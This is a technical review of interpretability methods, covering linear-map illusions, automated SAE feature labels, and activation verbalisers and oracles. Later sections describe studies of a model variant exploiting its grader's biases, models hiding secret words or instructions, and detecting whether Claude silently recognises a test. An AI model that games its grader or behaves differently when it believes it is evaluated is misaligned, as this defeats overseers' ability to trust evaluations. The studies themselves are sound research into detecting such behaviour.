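### Misleading swaps with linear maps

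Even linear maps can mislead researchers. In 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that needs only two directions in a layer.

Suppose the first unit is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for another, but later layers don't use it. The second unit is 0 for every input. A positive value there would make the network output "yes" and a negative value would make it output "no", but normally the output depends on other units. The two units are (−1, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run. Copying either unit from the source run into the base run doesn't change the output, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs.

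Now suppose researchers swap only the average of the two units. The average changes from −0.5 to 0.5 while the difference stays at −1, so the activations become (0, 1) and the network answers "yes". Swapping in the opposite direction gives (0, −1) and the answer "no". The average therefore appears to be a variable that controls the answer, although neither unit affects the answer in normal use.

Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, an author of the original paper, published a reply. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises both positions. Makelov and colleagues consider these swaps unfaithful because they use a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues answer that a variable the network uses may lie at an angle to such a direction, so a correct swap could also involve that direction. Sutter and colleagues add that, on Wu's account, whether the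 swaps are faithful depends partly on the definition of causality.

Wu's objection seems right, since involving an ignored direction doesn't prove that a swap is misleading. But the two-unit example offers better evidence that its swap is misleading. The second unit is 0 for every real input, so the swap puts the network into a state that it never reaches by itself.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that this check isn't enough in general, because a network may already use both directions for unrelated purposes. They tested Pythia-1b, which handles English agreement well, against an absurd algorithm in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. This algorithm wouldn't help the model produce correct English. But the model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that changes the verb, and a linear map can connect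 them. They call the result a parasite feature.

Rotations alone couldn't produce this effect consistently. The researchers succeeded with a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies any invertible linear function to two coordinates. In the two-unit example, a rotation can move the second unit by at most half the gap between the inputs on the first unit, which is 1 here. If the answer changed only when the second unit passed 3, no rotation would work, but a general linear map can multiply the gap by any factor before adding it to the second unit.

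They proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. They also proved a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

### A carry that the model hardly needs

No one would believe that a network uses an absurd algorithm, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues also tested one that experts had proposed in a published benchmark. It adds two-digit numbers and uses a variable to record whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, the variable records a carry and the answer is 91. If that value is replaced with "no carry" from 18 + 11, the algorithm predicts 81.

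Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these additions right, but rotations failed to match it to the algorithm. The slightly more flexible map succeeded, but two further checks suggested that the researchers had not found the carry.

First, they moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that the map had found, and recorded how the answer changed. Activations for sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. They ran the same test on whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, which the model uses to choose a verb. Before being moved, activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

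Second, they deleted the two dimensions. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The two dimensions may therefore have a small role, but the model doesn't depend on them for addition. The researchers point out that networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The model may also store a real carry elsewhere, in a non-linear form.

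### Limiting what the map can add

Researchers can respond by restricting the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares algorithms across networks, defines representations with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This limit should make parasite features harder to construct, because many of them depend on magnifying a small difference. But it would also hide a real variable that needs magnifying, so any fixed limit is a prior about how networks store information. Reporting accuracy at several levels of map complexity at least lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

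A second response is to test a nonsense algorithm with the same kind of map, as a randomised-prior control. If it scores as well as the proposed algorithm, the proposed algorithm's score is weak evidence that the network implements it. According to Sutter and colleagues, Arora and colleagues have already adapted Hewitt and Liang's random-label control for probes to causal abstraction. The gender rule is a more targeted control because it keeps the sentences and the verbs and replaces only the connection between them.

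Testing on new inputs also helps, but how much depends on how different they are from the training inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even complex maps could no longer match the algorithm to the 410-million-weight model with random weights. For the trained model, non-linear maps still matched perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. The earlier success with random weights had apparently depended on memorising names.

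Testing on new inputs doesn't expose every such map. The equality task used random numbers, so almost all the test items were new, and complex maps still scored over 80% on random networks. If a layer preserves the four items, a flexible map can learn to compare them itself, and the comparison will work on new items just as it would in a network that ran the algorithm. Fitting the same kind of map to a random copy of the network can expose this, because the random copy will also get a high score.

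## Feature labels written by a language model

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without first proposing an algorithm the network might use, because the SAE divides the network's activations into features by itself and a language model then labels each one. Human knowledge enters through the labels, since the language model learned from human writing.

### From activations to a label and a score

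An SAE approximates a layer's activations *h* by a sum *ĥ* of a few features from its dictionary. Each feature has a direction and, for a given input, a strength *z*ᵢ of zero or more. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α Σ *z*ᵢ

where α sets how strongly the SAE favours low total strength. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce the activations with strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7. The last one does it alone with strength 5, so the SAE uses that.

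Dictionaries often hold tens of thousands of features, too many to label by hand. Bills and colleagues automated labeling in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and most later pipelines follow the same steps.

1. Run many texts through the target model and record where each feature is active.
2. Collect the texts that activate one feature most strongly.
3. Ask a language model to write a label for what these texts have in common.
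4. Give the label and some other texts to a language model, which predicts where the feature will be active.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The match is the label's score.

Bills and colleagues labelled about 300,000 single neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL, not SAE features. They scored each label by the correlation between predicted and real activations over ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Researchers now mostly use cheaper tests. In detection, the scoring model only judges which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in a text fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection and open models together cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

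The labelling model contains information about which themes people find meaningful, and it receives mainly texts that activate the feature. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), labels based only on the strongest examples are concise and specific but do not cover the full range of a feature's activations.

A label can also come mostly from the labelling model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature from a network with random weights. In its three strongest examples, the feature was active on "Stark" in texts about the Starkville orchestra, a lighting firm called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The label described nouns for people or entities "having authority over something", though nothing in the three texts suggests authority.

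### Labels that predict too much

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found serious errors even in labels with high scores. They tested 300 of Bills's labels that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of his labels. A language model wrote sentences containing words that fitted each label, and the neurons were active on 64% of those words. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, didn't respond to "Thursday" in a test sentence. The researchers also searched for words that did activate the neurons, and only 50% of these fitted the labels.

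Bills's score misses such errors because its random texts seldom contain anything the label covers. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random texts does. Across the 300 labels, the correlation between the original score and accuracy on the new test was −0.1.

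The remedy is to score labels on near misses, which are texts that fit the label or resemble the feature's usual texts but don't activate it. Suppose a feature responds only to "Wednesday" and its label is "days of the week". A scorer that uses the label to predict activation will be right on all 50 texts that contain "Wednesday" and nearly all of 50 random texts. If the random texts are replaced with 50 that mention only other days, the scorer will be wrong on all of them, and its accuracy will fall to 50%.

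*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds near misses automatically by choosing texts in which the labelled feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and accepts the label if the average activation is higher for the first five. This test is easy to pass. If a feature responded only to "Wednesday", the label "days of the week" would pass if one of the first five texts mentioned Wednesday. *DECODE* (2026) also measures how well three independently written labels agree. Comparing labels may expose a careless one, but language models trained on similar writing could all produce labels with the same familiar theme.

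Huang and colleagues also tested whether labelled neurons affect the output by swapping activations, as in causal abstraction. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. Swapping a single neuron worked in none of their tasks, so they swapped groups. Groups chosen by their labels mostly did no better than random groups, except for labels about numbers. Groups chosen by how closely their activations followed the relevant words did far better. Concepts are often spread over many neurons, which is one reason for using SAEs, so these results don't carry over directly to SAE features, although the weakness of random test texts does.

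### Scoring without reading the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a website that stores SAE labels and scores. The activating texts were short excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation nearly always fell on the middle word. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

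Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The rule scored 0.880 when the marks in the inactive texts were placed at random instead. The language models also showed no clear sign of using the shortcut, though only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. The result therefore shows only that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that the labels are good, and it doesn't show that they are bad.

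Chen then built texts without this cue and ran a randomised-prior control by shuffling the labels among features. A commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right labels and 0.013 when it was given shuffled ones. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels contain information about their own features, even though a scorer can achieve a lot without them.

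### Random networks with readable features

A label can describe a feature correctly even if the network learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this with the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained separate SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
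- a similar random model that kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input) and the trained output vectors
- the model as it was before training began
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the three random versions overlapped with those for the trained version, while the noise control scored close to chance. Label scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. In Pythia-1b, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAE, but its labels scored about as well.

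Random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, though. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores separated trained from random single-layer networks, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the data.

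### Why random weights preserve words

Text has a structure of its own, and random weights don't destroy it. Any particular word is absent from most texts, and a random network still gives it a fixed vector. If an activation is a sum of a few directions *d*ᵢ with strengths *z*ᵢ, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*W*(Σ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ) = Σ *z*ᵢ(*Wd*ᵢ)

The strengths stay the same when the directions change, so an SAE can still find a feature that is active whenever a certain word appears. One feature from an untrained network was active on "papers" in phrases about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. "The word 'papers'" would be an accurate label. The noise control removes this regularity because "papers" no longer has a consistent vector.

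Real networks aren't a single matrix. Heap and colleagues also leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure of their input or also make it sparser. Their small simulations offer some support for both.

One proposed measure of a feature's abstractness is the entropy of its activation across words, −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word *j*. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 2 for a feature that responds equally to four. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way.

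High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature was learned, because features from the noise control also had high entropy. They responded to many unrelated words. Features with both high entropy and well-scored labels distinguished the trained models, so the two measures are best read together. A low-entropy feature may still be learned, since tracking a single word can be useful to a trained network.

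Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks, alongside measures of abstractness. They argue that average label scores can't show whether SAEs find learned features, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to find them. Other methods do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts in a network's raw units without an SAE, reports scores of 0.763 to 0.844 for three trained models and 0.603 to 0.679 for random versions of them.

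### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations with known features. They mixed 3,200 features into activations of 100 numbers, with some features much more common than others. Each type of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

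This experiment couldn't test labels, because the artificial features had no meaning that words could describe. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that, for this reason, automated label scores can't be checked against synthetic ground truth.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions on real activations. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The "frozen decoder" and "frozen encoder" versions kept the named part at its random starting values. The "soft-frozen decoder" version let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or more.

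The table shows results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, in a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well the best feature identifies a concept such as a profession, and guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact about a subject such as Paris without altering other facts about it.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
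| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features from each SAE and test the labels on 50 activating and 50 random texts. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Chanin scored another SAE five times and estimated that differences below 0.016 could be noise, so the 0.02 gap between the two SAEs is small even if it is real.

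The paper's conclusion that the random versions "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In its own significance tests, the fully trained SAE did better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

The soft-frozen SAE is also much less random than it sounds. Let *r* be a feature's starting direction and *f* a direction the network uses, nearly perpendicular to *r*. The direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to *f*, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has almost no chance of matching a given true feature exactly, but a partial match could be enough for a good label.

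Label scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both versions with a restricted decoder still had trained encoders, so the version with a frozen encoder is the fairest control for labels. About 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7. That is a lot for features with random encoder directions, but it leaves a trained SAE clear room to do better.

### Steering and repeated training

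In a steering test, researchers amplify a feature while the model writes and check whether the text changes as the label predicts. *SAEExplainer* compares the result with the effects of amplifying two random features. Labels should fail this test if they come from a random network, which can't write about any topic, or if they describe features that the trained network represents but doesn't use.

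Success is weaker evidence that the SAE has found the network's own features. In the editing test, a program encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" as SAE features and learns which values to copy from Tokyo to Paris so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. The program has so many features to choose from that it can combine arbitrary directions until the edit works, just as a flexible map can make a network appear to run an algorithm that it doesn't run. In a later layer of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test hardly distinguished trained from random parts there.

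Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with different random starting values and checked which features reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Removing stable features, which reappeared in nearly every run, damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable features also mentioned substrings (pieces of words) more often, in 38.9% of cases compared with 11.3% for stable features.

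The features that matter most in GPT-2 therefore don't depend on how the SAE was initialized. But Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the SAE, not the network. A random network also gives each word a fixed vector, so a feature for "papers" might reappear in every SAE trained on it. Stability scores need a random-network control as much as label scores do.

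## Language models that describe another model's activations

A language model can also describe activations without an SAE to divide them into features first. Researchers insert the activations that the target model computed for some text into a second language model, the verbaliser, which answers questions about them in ordinary prose. They might ask which country the person in the text comes from, or what information the target model is withholding. But the verbaliser learned about the world in its own training, so it can give a good answer that has little to do with the target model.

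### How the activations get in

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute activations for each token at every layer. The verbaliser's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the program changes the activations at that position.

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target model. It takes the target model's activations for a single token and uses them to replace those of a placeholder token in the verbaliser's prompt, such as "The name of the city is". Researchers usually repeat this for every layer of the verbaliser and count the result as correct if any output contains the right answer.

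Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, inserts the activations for all the tokens of a text into the verbaliser. It also fine-tunes that model beforehand on questions and answers about activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. Some ask about a chat model's hidden instructions, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others ask the verbaliser to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. An activation oracle adds the target's activations *v* to the placeholder's own numbers *h*, after rescaling them to the same length:

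*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. An activation of (0, 20) is then scaled down to that length, giving (0, 5), and added to *h* to give (3, 9). Only the direction of the target model's activation affects the sum, so the same oracle can accept activations of very different sizes.

Suppose the text is about a chess player, Alice Moreau, and the verbaliser's answer is that she is French. The target model may have learned this fact in training and recorded it in the activations. The text may also have mentioned France, and the verbaliser recovered that word. Or the verbaliser may have recovered only her name and guessed her nationality from it. Researchers hope for the first case. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's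 internals but not by prompting the model.

### The same questions without the activations

Li and colleagues started with a benchmark that earlier studies had used to show that verbalisers work. Its questions are about facts such as the currency of the United States, the sport an athlete plays or the constellation a star belongs to. They tested two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3 and Ministral, using each to verbalise its own activations. For the no-access baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, with no activations and no extra training. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact.

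| Method | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT did significantly better than the baseline on athletes with Llama 3 (0.84 against 0.76 for their sports) but worse on where dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58). If activations gave access to information that the text doesn't, LIT's advantage would probably be more consistent.

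The baseline is stronger evidence against the benchmark than against LIT. LIT never received the text, so it must have obtained at least the name of the country or athlete from the activations. The benchmark can't show whether the rest of the answer came from the activations or from the verbaliser, because both the target and the verbaliser encode facts such as the US currency being the dollar.

Reading the name from the activations is not trivial either. Li and colleagues used LIT to train Ministral on Llama 3's activations, and it scored 0.00 on questions about currencies, though it scores 0.85 on the same questions when given the text.

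Next they tested whether activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's results. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations in layer 15. They then gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3 the question and the reconstruction, which was often imperfect. With activations for all the tokens, this method averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. With activations for a single token, it averaged about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many attempts at each question, and with one source layer and one attempt, Patchscopes averaged only about 0.1.

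So a verbaliser could do this well by working out what the text was and answering from general knowledge, which researchers call text inversion. The experiment shows that LIT's score is not evidence against this, but it doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

### People who don't exist

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbaliser hasn't. Li and colleagues invented people, wrote biographies and interviews about them, and fine-tuned the target model on these texts. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The researchers then used verbalisers that had not been trained on any text about these people.

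The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, each person's attributes are typical for someone with that name. In the second, the attributes are shuffled among the people, and in the third, both the names and the attributes are made up. The table shows accuracy for two of the six attributes with Llama 3.

| Attributes | Country, text only | Country, Patchscopes | Country, LIT | Board game, text only | Board game, Patchscopes | Board game, LIT |
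|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT's lead in the first row is weak evidence that it found the target's knowledge. It named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only model, but Li and colleagues attribute the gap largely to LIT's training in giving short answers. The text-only model, which lacked this training, often ran past the 20-token limit. When the target was trained on shuffled facts, it still had facts to report, but they could no longer be guessed from names, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Given this target's activations, the verbalisers produced answers that matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on board games and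 sports, probably because there are few common ones and it gets an attempt at every layer.

The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence against the verbaliser than they seem, because a verbaliser that has never come across a made-up country would have to spell its name from the activations alone. The fact may also be hard to find in those activations. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the made-up facts, but a model can answer a question about someone even if the answer isn't readily available in every activation from text that mentions them. In a later experiment with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the target's activations scored only 0.18 to 0.38.

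In that experiment, Li and colleagues also trained the verbaliser on the made-up world. Averaged over the six attributes, Patchscopes reached 0.35 and LIT 0.24. Then they replaced the target with an ordinary Llama 3 that had never been trained on that world. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but Patchscopes averaged 0.37 and LIT 0.27.

These scores need careful interpretation because a guess among ten possible answers is right about one time in ten, and Patchscopes gets many guesses. The scores may also cover different people from the earlier ones. But guessing doesn't change where the made-up words came from. The ordinary Llama 3 had never encountered them, so any such word in an answer, right or wrong, came from the verbaliser.

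Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small models and mostly question-answering tasks, and that larger models might behave differently. They don't conclude that verbalisers are useless. They suggest collecting inputs that the target and the verbaliser answer differently, then checking whether the target's activations change what the verbaliser says.

### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

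Karvonen and colleagues had already tested their oracles on planted secrets, with more encouraging results. In the game Taboo, a target model has learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never to say it. The researchers didn't fine-tune the oracle for this task, and their prompts didn't contain the word. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In a second task, the target follows coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle for Llama 3.3 70B was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

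Text inversion can't explain success at Taboo, because even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt wouldn't contain "moon". General knowledge can't explain it either, unless the oracle guesses. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, calculate how often guessing could succeed. They asked four oracles the same questions about 20 target models, each with a different secret. Without activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all 20 models, so no method could be right more than one time in twenty. All four oracles did better than that with every method.

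This is consistent with the PersonaQA results. Any verbaliser has learned the word "moon", but not the name of a made-up board game. The target model also needs the secret word while it plays the game, so the word is likely to be in its activations. Someone's favourite drink is less likely to be there when nobody has asked about it. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles can recover biographical facts too, but Torrielli and colleagues left PersonaQA out of their study because it gave few correct answers.

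Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, agree that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate and attribute part of the problem to the training data. Many of LIT's training questions are about details of a prompt, and an oracle can best answer these by recovering the text or guessing. To create their own training questions, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half, which the oracle had to answer from the activations of the first half. They describe this work as part of a wider effort to train models to describe model internals in words, which also includes *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by Belinda Li and colleagues.

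Their collection of tests, AObench, includes one that uses identical tokens from different contexts. An oracle that only recovers those tokens should give the same answer each time. An oracle that recovers earlier parts of the text would still pass, so the test rules out only the crudest form of inversion. With the new questions, activations from several layers and a few smaller changes, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

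Bauer and colleagues also found that earlier tests had been unfair to oracles in some respects. One oracle answered "no" to nearly every question about whether a model was flattering the user, so it was right only half the time. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user. Another task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given one token's activations and 2.10 when given 50. With about 20 tokens, it matched a model that read the text instead.

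The strictest no-access baseline would be a model trained the same way as the oracle but given the full text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the baseline did about as well as the oracle. They don't trust the run enough to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would add little for someone who only wants to monitor a model's behaviour, though they could still show what a particular activation contains.

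### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

An oracle writes a fluent answer whether or not the activations support it. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using 6,000 Taboo questions for each of four oracles. One method asks the oracle to state its confidence from 0 to 100. Another, forced choice, skips the written answer and calculates the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words. In the table, "separation" is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

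| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Separation, written confidence | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.414 | 0.646 | 0.516 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.234 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.217 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.433 | 0.550 | 0.531 | 0.959 |

The written number is worthless. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong.

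Nearly all of the oracle's wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 candidate words. The oracle instead fell back on "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice still found the right word, so the activations had conveyed some information about it that the oracle's writing habits kept out of its free-text answer.

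Like methods that use concept lists, forced choice always picks something on the list, so it would still name one of the 20 words if the secret were a 21st. Someone auditing a model for an unknown goal has no such list, and Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question 20 times in that case and using the share of answers that agree. Bauer and colleagues tried a similar filter on Taboo. Accuracy was 46.6% without the filter and 94.3% in the roughly one-fifth of cases where at least eight out of ten answers agreed.

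Agreement among an oracle's answers is reassuring only because the Taboo answers vary with the target model. If an oracle answered "France" for everyone named Alice Moreau, its answers would agree perfectly whatever the activations contained.

### Explanations that have to rebuild the activations

All the oracles above learned from questions with known answers. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs none. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. A verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a few paragraphs of text. A reconstructor receives only this text and produces an activation *ĥ*. Training minimises the average of

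‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

over a large collection of activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and the ones that lead to a better reconstruction earn a higher reward.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does only as well as always predicting the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. For example, if always predicting the average gives an error of 0.50 and the natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

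This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Two copies of a language model could develop a code that people can't read, and in early runs some NLAs did drift into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To start from readable text, the researchers have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise hundreds of thousands of passages and train both models on the summaries before the main training. This initial training alone gives a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The objective also normally includes a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from the wording it started with.

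The prior here is Claude's idea of what a language model might be thinking about, and the KL penalty plays much the same role as λ. The prompt for the summaries tells Claude to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage, although Claude sees only the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. Some of Claude's influence is easy to see, since its summaries consist of short paragraphs with bold headings and the explanations keep that style to the end of training.

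### False details and useful edits

The explanations contain many false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 generated the false claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source. False claims typically fit the theme of the text but get a detail wrong, as this one does. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim from an explanation also damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too inconsistent to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

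Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, advises people to read for themes and to confirm findings by other methods. This advice is sensible, but it rests on patterns in claims that researchers could check against a text. Nobody knows whether those patterns also hold for claims about what the model is thinking, which are the claims people want from an NLA. A good guesser would also get broad themes right without seeing the activations.

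Editing an explanation provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activations mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the older Haiku 3.5 at another layer.

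The researchers point out that adding a "mouse" direction might make any model more likely to write "mouse". Their second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude gave even ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no numbers, so the effect must have come through the meaning of "reward" in some way. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

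The researchers also use NLAs to detect whether Claude thinks a conversation is a test without saying so. By this measure, Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Text inversion is again a possible explanation, since the verbaliser could recover the problem's text from the activation and infer for itself that it came from a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely when the verbaliser receives only a single activation, but call this speculation. Adding a "this is a test" direction to Claude's activations raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried. This shows that the verbaliser can detect the idea when it is present, but not that it was present in the unaltered runs.

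In an auditing game, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned about the biases of its grading system from fabricated documents, and was exploiting those biases. Agents with an NLA found this out 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and those without one less than 3% of the time. The NLA wasn't trained on the fabricated documents, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned. Given Li's last experiment, it is unclear how much of the answer came from the activations and how much from the copy. The difference may hardly matter to an auditor, since the copy and the target contain the same knowledge, but it matters to anyone who wants to say that the model was thinking about its grader at a particular word. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the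 unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two sources.

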